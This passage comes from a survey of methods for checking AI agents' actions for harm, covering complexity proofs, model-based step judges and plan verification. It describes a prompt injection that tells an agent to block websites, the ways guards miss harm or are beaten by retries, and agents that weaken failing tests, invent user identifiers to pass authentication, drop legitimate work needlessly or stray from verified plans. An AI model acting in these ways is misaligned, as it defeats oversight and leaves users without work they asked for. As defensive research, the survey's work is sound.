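| B | Makes b false |

All the variables start out false, and the only bad fact is that b is false. It may help to read b as "a backup exists". G then makes a backup if two tests have succeeded, and B deletes it. (The published proof has G make b false, which must be a misprint, because no sub-plan could then remove the harm.)

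A plan of six actions has 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 sub-plans, counting the full plan and the empty one. Here are six of them.

| Actions kept | x, y | c1, c2 | b after G | b at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | true, true | true, false | false | false |
| All except B | true, true | true, false | false | false |
| All except Y | true, false | true, true | true | false |
| C1, C2, G | false, false | false, true | false | false |
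| X, C1, C2, G | true, false | true, true | true | **true** |
| Y, C1, C2, G | false, true | true, true | true | **true** |

Only the last two of the 64 avoid the harm. Both leave out B and exactly one of X and Y, and keep everything else. The plan therefore fails do-no-harm. A checker that left out one action at a time would do six re-runs, find the harm in all of them and wrongly pass the plan.

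The two successful sub-plans correspond to the formula's two solutions, x true with y false and the reverse. The same correspondence holds for larger formulas. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a plan of n + m + 2 actions, and choosing which of the first n actions to skip amounts to choosing which variables are false. If the formula has no solution, the plan passes, but the checker must somehow rule out all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments to establish this. A checker that always finished in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 does not run in polynomial time.

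This construction depends on a demanding idea of harm. The backup is missing at the start and stays missing while the agent carries out the full plan. Under Weld and Etzioni's weaker notion, which excuses harm already present at the start, one simulation would be enough to pass the plan. Under do-no-harm, the agent is at fault because some selection of its own actions would have created a backup, even though it may have had no practical way to find that selection.

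### How long brute force takes

The obvious way to apply the sub-plan test is to run every sub-plan. Suppose each run takes one microsecond, which is plausible for a small model in which an action changes only a few variables.

| Actions in the plan | Sub-plans | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
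| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | 37,000 years |

Each additional action doubles the checking time, so better hardware helps very little. A thousand processors working in parallel can handle only about ten more actions than one processor can in the same time.

A microsecond per sub-plan is also far too optimistic for an agent that uses a shell, since no exact model of shell commands exists. The checker might instead restore a copy of the disk in a sandbox and run the commands there. At one second per sub-plan, checking a plan of ten actions takes 17 minutes, and checking a plan of twenty takes 12 days.

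These are running times for brute-force checking. A cleverer method may be much faster on a particular plan, because the theorem concerns only the worst case.

### Ruling out every alternative plan

Checking a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle requires considering plans that the agent never proposed. A counterexample to a utilitarian verdict can be any sequence of available actions and may be exponentially long, whereas a counterexample under do-no-harm is always part of the plan and so no longer than it.

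Suppose an agent has forty switches, all off, and forty actions. Action k turns switch k on and all lower-numbered switches off, but it can run only if switch k is off and all the lower-numbered ones are on. The switches behave like a binary counter, so the shortest plan that turns them all on has 2<sup>40</sup> − 1 actions, about 1.1 trillion. If the best state is the one with every switch on, that plan is the shortest example that proves the agent could have done better. Simulating it once at a microsecond per action would take about 13 days. The checker still needs little memory, because it stores only the current state and not the whole plan, which is why the problem lies in PSPACE.

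Lindner and colleagues use very short plans to prove that these problems are also among the hardest in PSPACE. For utilitarianism, they start with an arbitrary planning task and give all its facts and actions a value of zero. They add two new facts, each worth 1, and two new actions. The first action can be used at any time and makes the first fact true. The second makes the second fact true, but can be used only once the agent has achieved the original goal. The plan to be judged consists of the first new action alone, so its final state is worth 1. The agent could have reached a state worth 2 if and only if the original task has a solution, so judging this one-action plan requires deciding whether an arbitrary planning task can be solved.

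The proof for the Asimovian principle uses a plan with no actions. The agent starts without having achieved some goal, and the only bad fact is that the goal is unachieved. Doing nothing is then wrong exactly if some plan achieves the goal. These checks are therefore hard because of the variety of things the agent could do, and keeping the proposed plan short doesn't make them easier. An agent with a general-purpose shell has a practically unlimited choice of actions.

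Checking is much easier if somebody supplies the alternative plan. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) studied plans that an agent ranks by a prioritized list of values, each written as a rule in temporal logic. One plan is better than another if, at the highest priority level where they differ, it satisfies all the values the other satisfies and at least one more.

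Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, or sound an air horn. It ranks the value of never doing anything dangerous first, the value of never annoying anyone second, and normally its desire to arrive without delay last. The robot therefore asks when the delivery is not urgent and it is away from the operating theatre. For an urgent delivery, the hospital can rank the desire to arrive without delay above the value of not annoying people, and the robot then sounds the horn. The horn is dangerous near the theatre, so the robot asks there even if the delivery is urgent.

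A checker can compare two given plans in polynomial time by simulating both and evaluating every value on each. Grandi and colleagues point out that a single value or set of values always decides the comparison, which provides an explanation for the result. But determining whether a better plan exists, up to a given length, is PSPACE-complete. So is determining whether any plan can satisfy all the values at once.

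A limit of a trillion actions on a plan's length takes only thirteen digits to write down, so the better plan can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. If the checker considers only alternatives of polynomial length, a better plan is a short proof that one exists, and ruling out such plans is a problem in co-NP, like do-no-harm. A developer who would never expect the agent to carry out a trillion steps loses nothing by setting a lower limit. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with plan length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion plans of ten steps.

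### Harm in causal models

Researchers who study causation have reached similar results. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes the world with variables and equations that determine each variable from others. An event harms someone if three conditions hold. First, the outcome must be worse for that person than some default level, such as still having the thesis. Second, some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome, with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the event may meet the first two conditions, which keeps irrelevant actions from counting as causes.

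Holding variables fixed gives more intuitive answers than the sub-plan test when something else would have caused the same harm. In the example with the scheduled script, the sub-plan test clears the agent because the script would have deleted the thesis anyway. But the thesis was already gone when the script ran, so the checker is allowed to hold fixed the fact that the script removed nothing. If the checker then omits the agent's deletion, the thesis survives, so the deletion caused the loss.

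Having to choose which variables to hold fixed adds to the checker's work. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event did harm is DP-complete. DP contains the problems that combine a question in NP with a question in co-NP. Here, the NP question is whether a suitable alternative and set of fixed variables exist, and the co-NP question is whether no smaller part of the event would be enough. DP-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete or co-NP-complete ones, and probably harder.

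They also measure the amount of harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the better alternative or the default level, whichever is lower. The checker takes the largest such gap. Computing it is not much harder than deciding whether harm occurred. A checker with access to a solver for NP problems can find the amount by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which takes about ten calls to the solver if there are a thousand possible outcomes.

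If the checker holds nothing fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of combinations of values that the event can take. Beckers and colleagues describe this version as quite feasible and often sufficient. A single action, which the agent either takes or skips, has only two combinations, but a whole plan of forty actions has 2<sup>40</sup>, the same number as in the sub-plan test. Checking whether one particular deletion caused the loss therefore takes little computation, while checking whether anything in the plan did can take a great deal. Beckers and colleagues don't expect complexity to be a major obstacle in practice, since many cases of interest have few variables.

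Two results on the time needed to check deontology differ, but they can both be correct because each applies to its own formal version of the theory. Stenseke and Balkenius, who call the results conflicting, cite the older one in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. In 2005, Reynolds found that both consequentialism (the family of theories that judge actions by their results) and deontology need exponential time in the worst case. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel put deontology at linear time in their 2020 journal article. Deontology takes linear time if the developer has already given every action a moral value, because the checker only has to read those values. A checker that had to derive them from general duties would have much more to do.

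### Plans that run arbitrary programs

All the problems so far have an algorithm that always gives the right answer eventually. But if the plan can include running an arbitrary program, as when a coding agent writes and executes a script, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the plan will cause harm.

The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it correctly for all programs. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program T and input, we could write a new program that first runs T on that input in isolation, where it can't affect any files, and then deletes every copy of the thesis. The new program destroys the thesis exactly if T finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether T finishes by examining the new program, which contradicts Turing's result, so a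 perfect harm checker can't exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They reasoned that an algorithm for containing a superintelligent program would have to predict whether the program will harm people, and that this is impossible in general. The argument doesn't depend on the program's intelligence, so it applies equally to a checker for short scripts written by a beginner.

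The result also doesn't depend on a sophisticated definition of harm. Even the simple rule that at least one copy of the thesis must survive is undecidable if the guard has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. But the guard can instead let the program run and intercept the call that would delete the last copy, as Schneider's monitors do. The result therefore limits checks made before execution but not this kind of inline check, at least for rules that identify a bad event.

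Limits on time and memory also weaken the result. Whether a program will destroy the thesis *within an hour* is decidable, because the checker can run it for an hour in an accurate copy of its environment. That check takes as long as the job itself, and an accurate copy may be hard to make. A computer with finite memory must eventually halt or repeat itself forever, so in principle an algorithm can determine which it will do. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible contents, so this method is impractical.

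Finally, a checker can approve the programs it can show to be harmless, reject those it can show to be harmful, and block or escalate the rest without deciding whether they are harmful. Turing's result means that some programs will always be left undecided, but it does not establish how many of the scripts agents actually write are among them.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) surveyed results like these across consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The reasons include the number of possible plans, the difficulty of inferring causes from uncertain evidence, environments that change or are only partly observable, the strategic behaviour of others, and the limits of logic and learning.

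Whether this follows depends on what "perfect" means. If a perfect machine must give the right verdict on every plan, including plans that run arbitrary programs, the halting argument shows that it can't exist. For ordinary planning tasks, a machine could in principle always give the right verdict by trying every possibility. It couldn't also always be fast if P differs from NP (for do-no-harm) or from PSPACE (for utilitarianism), but neither inequality has been proved.

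Worst-case results also concern inputs of unlimited size. If a guard has an exact and fast model and accepts only plans of up to twenty actions, it can apply the do-no-harm test perfectly by brute force in about a second. It would have to reject longer plans or ask the agent to split them, and checking each part alone may miss harm that depends on actions in two different parts.

A guard can also be designed to rule out only missed harms. If it blocks every plan it can't clear in time, it never lets a harmful plan through, provided its model is right. Agent-C's two-minute limit on its solver works this way. The guard's errors are then all false alarms, and no complexity theorem predicts how many there will be.

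Some of Stenseke's other grounds, such as incomplete information, support the conclusion better, but they have little to do with running time. If the model used for the sub-plan test wrongly treats an overwrite as harmless, the test will give the same wrong answer however many times the plan is re-run in that model, so faster algorithms would not help.

Stenseke sees the practical consequence as a trade-off between the best decision and one that is good enough for the available time. According to the survey, if limits on computation also constrain human moral thinking, it is unreasonable to expect a person to solve every problem a moral theory poses.

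Stenseke and Balkenius measured this trade-off in a small simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions whose consequences were worth between −40 and +40. For each decision, one algorithm tried every action and compared the results. A second took any action known to have a positive result, which was much faster but led to worse outcomes. A third worked out the best action once for each situation and stored it as a rule. It did as well as the first while using a twentieth of the computation.

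The third algorithm could rely on its rules because the simulated consequences never changed. If a guard checked the safe disk plan and stored the verdict "deleting the thesis is harmless", that verdict would become wrong as soon as somebody erased the tape. To reuse a verdict safely, the guard also has to store the conditions under which the verdict holds and recheck them each time.

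## The case for paying a model to judge each step

Developers usually have neither a complete list of harms to turn into rules for an agent with a general-purpose shell nor an exact model for comparing its plan with the alternatives. They can instead show a learned model the trace and the proposed action and ask whether the action looks harmful. Each check requires a model call, which takes from about a tenth of a second to several seconds, whereas AgentSpec evaluates a written rule in about three milliseconds.

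Some developers already consider this overhead acceptable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands and file changes by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people tire of clicking "approve" and stop paying attention, while a sandbox needs new configuration for each capability the agent gains. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check of each action would replace approval requests by default on most plans.

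### What the judge looks for

A guard may need to know what the user has authorised or where an instruction came from, and a developer can rarely list every case in advance. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard that answers "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and gave it short profiles of the agent's users. The guard needs to ask before a routine file change it would normally allow if the user wants to approve every irreversible step, and it can skip the usual confirmation when the user has already cleared a change.

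The source of an instruction matters because of prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in the data an agent reads. In one test case, a user asks an agent to read a tweet. The tweet contains an order to block Amazon, PayPal and two other sites on a company network, and the agent prepares to obey. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that caught this without a rule about blocking websites. The guard prompts a model to write four to seven sentences on what the action is based on, whether it serves a legitimate goal, what will happen if it runs, and whether the consequences are harmful.

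To train the guard, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of traces with the same history but different actions at the risky step. They added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so the model could not simply learn that some tools are bad.

Other guards predict the state an action will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) argues that such predictions help a guard recognise long-term risks, but finds that they are limited by the model's reasoning and the safety policy. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that using a language model for these predictions can add a lot of computation to each check. For example, *SeerGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that operate phone apps, takes about 1.65 seconds and 3,400 tokens per step. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more heavily on predictions does not steadily improve safety.

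### Reading, writing and trying again

A model-based check takes as long as the model needs to read the input and write an answer. The model can process many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time, so an output token takes much longer than an input token.

Chen and colleagues timed guard models on 277 steps from 50 test cases, running the guards on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor (GPU). Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to classify chat messages, wrote an average of three tokens per step (little more than "safe" or "unsafe") and took 0.15 seconds. Safety Sentry wrote 78 tokens, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user, and took 1.57 seconds. It has about half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3, so it probably reads at least as fast. If both guards read similar inputs, Safety Sentry spent about 1.4 of its 1.57 seconds writing.

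The order of the output also affects the delay. Safety Sentry writes brief reasoning, then its decision, then the explanation for the user, so software can act on the decision before the explanation is finished. StepGuard's format puts the whole analysis before the verdict, so the agent has to wait for all of it.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that outputs only one token, "allow" or "block". Its developers set the time limit as a fixed fraction of the application's own processing time, which came to a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. A guard can also keep its reasoning but shorten it. In *MobileGrail* (2026), which tests guards small enough to run on a phone, cutting one model's output from 118 tokens to about 70 reduced its generation time by 38–40%. The median time per check fell by only 21–27%, because the model still had to process its input.

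Giving a verdict without an explanation makes the check faster but may add time afterwards. A person who sees only "unsafe" has to work out what is wrong from the trace, and an agent that receives only a refusal has to guess what to change. Each time the agent tries again, it makes another model call and the guard runs another check.

### How reading grows with the trace

Suppose each check reads *p* tokens of fixed text, such as instructions and tool descriptions, plus a trace that grows by *d* tokens per step. If the guard rereads everything each time, it reads *np* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table below uses 2,000 tokens of fixed text, 1,000 new tokens per step and an answer of 200 tokens.

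| Steps | Tokens read without a cache | Tokens newly read with a perfect cache | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 250,000 | 22,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 5.25 million | 102,000 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 126 million | 502,000 | 100,000 |

At 500 steps, the guard without a cache reads about 250 times as many new tokens as the guard with a perfect one.

Even with caching, the model has to read the stored results for earlier tokens each time it processes a new one. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) reports that, as traces grow, storing and moving these results uses more resources than any other part of the process. Trimming or summarising early text can make this worse, because it invalidates the stored results for everything after it.

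The order of the prompt also affects how much of it can be cached, because ordinary caching works only up to the first difference between two inputs. StepGuard's prompt puts the list of available tools after the trace and the proposed action. Since the trace and the action change at every step, the guard must process the tool list again each time, even if the list has not changed. Moving the list ahead of the trace would let the guard cache it.

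Caching also leaves writing time unchanged. In the MobileGrail tests, it reduced reading time by 48% for one model and 71% for another. The median time per check fell by only 18% for the first model, which spends most of its time writing, but by 56% for the second.

A guard can instead limit how much of the trace it reads, which caps the time per check but may exclude evidence it needs. The guard in TRIAD, a system described below, accepts at most 16,384 tokens, or about 14 steps at the rates in the table. If the agent copied the thesis to tape 30 steps ago, a guard that reads only recent steps won't see the evidence that deleting the disk copy is safe. It must either raise a false alarm or allow the deletion without that evidence.

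Published timings show little about this growth because most come from short tasks. Zheng and colleagues' agent made about four guarded calls per task, Chen and colleagues' test cases averaged between five and six steps, and the TRIAD timings come from tasks of at most five steps.

### StepGuard: 2.5 seconds per task

StepGuard is a model with four billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues placed it in front of every tool call in AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains prompt injections. When StepGuard blocks a call, the agent receives a request to reconsider, but not the guard's analysis.

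On average, a StepGuard check took 599.9 milliseconds and produced 195.5 tokens. With 4.22 checks per task, checking took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of task time, which implies that a whole task took about 35 seconds. StepGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks (90.7%, against 89.7% without a guard).

Zheng and colleagues also timed an older guard, ShieldAgent-THU, under the same conditions. Each check took 49% longer than StepGuard's, and the agent made 5.86 guarded calls per task instead of 4.22, so the total checking time per task was more than twice StepGuard's, at 5.25 seconds. Tasks took about nine seconds longer overall, and the extra checking accounts for less than three of those seconds. False alarms are a likely cause of the rest, because they send the agent looking for another route. In a separate test,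 ShieldAgent-THU wrongly flagged 58% of harmless actions.

StepGuard did worse on AgentHarm, which mixes openly malicious requests with harmless ones. The agent's score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but its completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. The figure of 2.53 seconds per task doesn't account for the harmless tasks the agent no longer completed.

### TRIAD: feedback that the agent can use

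Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, designed TRIAD for requests that mix harmless and harmful parts. If a prompt injection appears in the middle of a legitimate task, for example, blocking everything stops the attack but also the user's work. TRIAD's guard, a nine-billion-parameter model, can therefore return "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" includes written feedback, which the agent uses to revise its next step. The guard then checks the revision, and this cycle can repeat up to three times.

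Sun and colleagues timed TRIAD with Qwen3-32B as the agent, running the guard on one NVIDIA A100 GPU and the agent on two. The average time per step rose from 1.88 seconds to 6.98. The guard's own work probably accounts for most of the extra 5.10 seconds, and the agent's revisions for the rest. Even the smallest increase was 2.23 seconds, and in their count of 12,075 planning rounds, the guard requested an update in only 1,885, or 16%. If the timed steps had a similar share of updates, and a revision takes as long as the original step, the first check took about four seconds on average, and revisions and repeat checks added about one.

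In return, across four agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74.5% to 10.4%, and the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's original task while under attack rose from 28.5% to 68.6%. The ability to ask for an update is not enough by itself. When Sun and colleagues put an older guard, TS-Guard, into the same framework with Qwen3-32B, attacks hidden in tool results succeeded slightly less often than with TRIAD's own guard (4.2% against 6.1%), but the agent completed only 0.6% of the original tasks, compared with 61.6% with TRIAD's guard.

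Extra reasoning did not help the guard model much. Sun and colleagues tested the untrained version of their guard with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on raised refusals of harmful tasks from 97.7% to 98.3%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 36.9% to 42.6%.

### Three general-purpose judges at once

A developer can also use a general model as the judge, without special training. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 perform three checks before each tool call, for missing or invalid arguments, for a required tool that the agent skipped, and for irrelevant or redundant calls. These problems are mostly mistakes, though some could cause harm, such as cancelling an order before checking whether the customer is eligible to cancel it.

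The three checks run at the same time, so the agent waits only for the slowest. The developer still pays for all three, and one retry brings the total to six model calls. Naik and colleagues do not report how much time or money this took.

In a test on 580 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and made 2 of the 429 previously successful scenarios fail. This false-alarm rate of 0.5% is per scenario, and scenarios averaged only about two rounds of tool calls, so the rate would probably be higher on longer tasks.

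### Putting the judgement into the agent's instructions

The cheapest alternative to a separate judge is to have the agent's own model do the judging. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2027) collected 461 records of coding agents misbehaving and turned them into 15 conditional instructions. One tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. The agent loads only the instructions relevant to its current work, so it has little extra text to read.

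Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times with AgentGuard and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour.

| Average or share of runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $0.158 | $0.162 |
| Time per run | 93.3 s | 97.0 s |
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
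| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The cost rose by 2.5% and the time by 3.9%. Both figures may understate the increase for an agent that follows the instructions to the end of a task, because runs tend to be short when the agent gives up early. Unlike the guards discussed so far, AgentGuard can't intercept actions, so an agent that ignores or misreads an instruction can still carry out the harmful action.

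### Which figures can be compared

| System | Model size and hardware | Tokens written per check | Added time | Relative to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 4 billion parameters, GPU not stated | 195.5 | 0.60 s per check | 7.24% of total task time |
| Safety Sentry | 4 billion, one A40 | 78 | 1.57 s per step | 42% of the agent's 3.75 s step |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion, one A40 | 3 | 0.15 s per step | 4% of the same step |
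| TRIAD | 9 billion, one A100 | at most 512 | 5.10 s per step, with revisions | 271% of the agent's 1.88 s step |
| AgentGuard | no separate model | none | 3.7 s per run | 3.9% of a 93.3 s run |

Zheng and colleagues ran StepGuard and ShieldAgent-THU with the same agent, tasks and serving software, so the two guards' times can be compared. Safety Sentry's and Llama Guard 3's times are also comparable, because both models ran on the same GPU and the same steps. However, the two models do different jobs, and Llama Guard 3 was not built to judge actions. On one of Zheng and colleagues' single-step tests, Llama Guard 3 scored 26 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, while StepGuard scored 93.

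StepGuard's 0.60 seconds is not directly comparable with Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds. The two models are about the same size, but StepGuard generated two and a half times as many tokens in less than half the time, taking about 3 milliseconds per token to Safety Sentry's 20. This difference in speed is more likely due to hardware and serving software than to how the guards judge harm.

The percentages have different baselines as well. StepGuard's 7.24% is a share of total task time, including checks, while Safety Sentry's 42% is relative to the agent's own time. As a share of the agent's time and the check combined, Safety Sentry's figure would be 30% and TRIAD's would be 73%. The percentages also depend on the agent's speed. The same 1.57-second check would take 84% as long as a step by the faster agent in the TRIAD tests.

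Supporters of model-based checks usually argue that the delay is acceptable because it is a fraction of the agent's own thinking time. In these tests, that was true of StepGuard and Safety Sentry, but TRIAD's checks and revisions took longer than the agent's original work. Sun and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for the added safety.

Average time per task can hide the delay from checking when a guard stops some tasks early. With SeerGuard, the average fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes, but a user with a harmless task would still wait for every check.

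### Coverage without a guarantee

A model can't guarantee that its verdicts are correct. Agent-C never let an agent break its encoded policy, whereas Zheng and colleagues state that StepGuard provides no formal guarantee. Of the 575 StepGuard mistakes they examined, 307 were false alarms and 268 were missed harms. Harmless uses of sensitive tools were the most common kind of false alarm, at 44%.

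Retries can weaken the protection further. If a guard misses 10% of harmful actions and an agent proposes three harmful variants in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 27%, assuming the guard's errors are independent. The real chance may be lower if the errors are correlated, or higher if an attacker searches for wording that fools the guard. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the guard.

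Supporters reply that a guarantee covers only the harms in the rules. A model checking a command to overwrite the thesis, with context showing that the file is irreplaceable, might detect the danger even if no rule mentions overwriting.

Some evidence supports this wider coverage. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk, malicious requests and prompt injections hidden in the data an agent reads. They tested it on completed traces involving six other sources, such as corrupted tool output. It judged 74.9% of them correctly, compared with 49.6% for the same model without the training and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources. The benefit of training carried over to unfamiliar risks, but the model still misjudged about a quarter of the traces.

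That error rate is too high for a judge to be the only protection for something irreplaceable. It is much easier to accept for the many smaller harms that nobody would write a rule about. A developer can use both a judge and rules, since a rule that protects the thesis adds only milliseconds to a check that already takes half a second or more. Developers can also spend less by calling the judge only for doubtful actions.

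A judge that sees one proposed action at a time can also miss danger that builds up over several steps, and better training may not fully fix this. StepGuard's 268 missed harms included 47 of this kind. The early steps may be harmless on their own, and by the time the danger is clear from the trace, the agent may already have done something it can't undo.

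## The case for verifying the whole plan before it runs

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a later one, paying with two travel certificates. The airline accepts only one certificate per booking. The cancellation breaks no rule, so a guard that checks one action at a time allows it and then correctly blocks the booking, leaving the traveller without a flight. A checker that had the whole plan could have rejected it before the agent cancelled the original flight.

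A step-by-step guard also cannot ensure that the agent takes required later steps, such as closing a file it opened or reading back a file it wrote. Given a written plan, a verifier can check whether every branch includes these steps before the agent does anything.

Supporters of plan verification add that a verified plan shows a blocked agent how to continue. Some agents need that help. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) put a step-by-step guard on customer-service agents that ran on two small open-weight models. The guard intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time, and almost never on complex retail tasks. When they reached the goal unsafely, they mostly did so by inventing user identifiers to get past the authentication step.

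*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), notes that nobody has replicated Sah's figures. Stronger agents may also cope better, since Agent-C blocked calls without reducing the useful work of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The survey attributes this to Agent-C's ability to generate a permitted call in place of a rejected one. But replacing one call doesn't help if an earlier action has already left no safe way to finish the task.

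### Plans that a program can check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that verifies a language-model agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. The model writes the plan as a *guarded transition system*, which is essentially a flowchart. Each state is a stage of the job. Each arrow leads to another state and includes at most one action. An arrow may also have a condition, called a guard, on the results so far, such as "the booking is less than 24 hours old". The plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is done, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely go on.

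The verifier also needs two kinds of specification. A *tool contract* gives a precondition that a tool's inputs must meet and a postcondition that its outputs will meet. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A *policy formula* restricts the whole sequence of calls. For example, an airline's rule that an agent must confirm that no flight has been flown before cancelling a reservation becomes:

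∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c, c′.reservation = c.reservation, c′.result = true

The formula requires every cancellation c to have an earlier flown-status check c′ on the same reservation that returned "true" (no flights flown). Other formulas track where a value came from, such as a rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of that reservation.

Soteria turns the plan and the specifications into proof conditions and sends them to Dafny, a program verifier that uses the Z3 solver. For each state s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. When it follows an arrow, Soteria adds the arrow's condition and the postcondition of the tool the arrow calls. If several arrows lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or". Dafny must then prove three things.

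| Check | Proof condition | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tool contracts | Σ(s) and the arrow's condition together imply the tool's precondition | It may request a payment of zero |
| Progress | Some combination of values satisfies Σ(s), and Σ(s) implies that at least one outgoing arrow is open | It has branches for bookings under and over 24 hours old, but none for exactly 24 |
| Policy | Every policy formula holds at every final state | It cancels without checking the flown status |

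One formula covers bookings of every age, so Dafny does not have to simulate a booking made one hour ago, then two hours ago, and so on.

### The missing flown-status check

He and colleagues illustrate this with the request "Cancel reservation RES123", under a simplified policy that also requires the customer to have booked within the last 24 hours. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if 24 or fewer have passed. Otherwise, it refuses. The plan does not check whether the passenger has already flown.

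To test the policy formula, Soteria adds bookkeeping variables that exist only in the proof, including a step counter, a log of calls for each action a formula mentions, and a record of which tool results contributed to each variable. At every final state, each entry in the cancellation log must have a matching earlier entry in the flown-check log.

| Plan and case | Cancellation log | Flown-check log | Result |
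|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, recent booking | One entry | Empty | Formula fails |
| Original plan, older booking | Empty | Empty | Formula holds |
| Check added but result ignored, recent booking | One entry | One earlier entry, result unknown | Proof fails |
| Check added, with refusal unless the result is "true", recent booking | One entry | One earlier entry, result "true" | Formula holds |

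The failure on recent bookings is enough for Dafny to reject the original plan before the agent looks anything up. Adding the missing call isn't enough to fix the plan, which also needs a branch in case the tool reports that the passenger has flown.

Required later steps work the same way, except that the matching log entry must come after the action. Soteria also tests the formulas at halting states, so Dafny rejects a plan that writes a file and then halts before reading it back.

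A plan can pass all three checks without being useful, for example by looking up the reservation and then refusing every request.

### Repairs, sub-plans and the runtime monitor

When a proof fails, Soteria returns the failed condition to the model, which rewrites the plan, up to eight times. Large plans are hard to repair this way, so Soteria keeps a library of separately verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The main plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and Dafny verifies the main plan using only the sub-plan's contract, not its internal steps.

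He et al. measured the effect of sub-plans on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. With sub-plans, the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8, and Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans instead of 38 of 60. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23% to 49%. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, whereas without sub-plans, policy failures tended to persist through retries because the whole plan needed redesigning.

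If no version passes, the agent uses the one that came closest, with warnings about the unproved rules. Because an agent can also depart from a verified plan, Soteria has a guard, SpecMonitor, that checks every proposed call. It adds the call to the trace and evaluates the relevant formulas on the actual values, which needs no solver and takes very little time compared with a model call. With the monitor, the median step time fell from about 2.5 seconds to 1, because early blocks kept the agent from long detours.

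After a block, the agent consults the rest of its plan, which Soteria displays as a shrinking flowchart. The agent may still take actions outside the plan if the monitor allows them. In a stricter mode, it may take only planned actions, so it can't look up a second reservation for the customer halfway through, even though the lookup is harmless.

Adding Soteria's components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks shows how much each contributes.

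| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed without a violation | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guard | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plus verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Plus runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone gained one task with GPT-5.4-mini and none with Gemini. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed the verifier, but its agent still committed 12 violations, probably by departing from those plans. The monitor, a step-by-step guard of the kind that plan verification is supposed to improve on, removed every violation.

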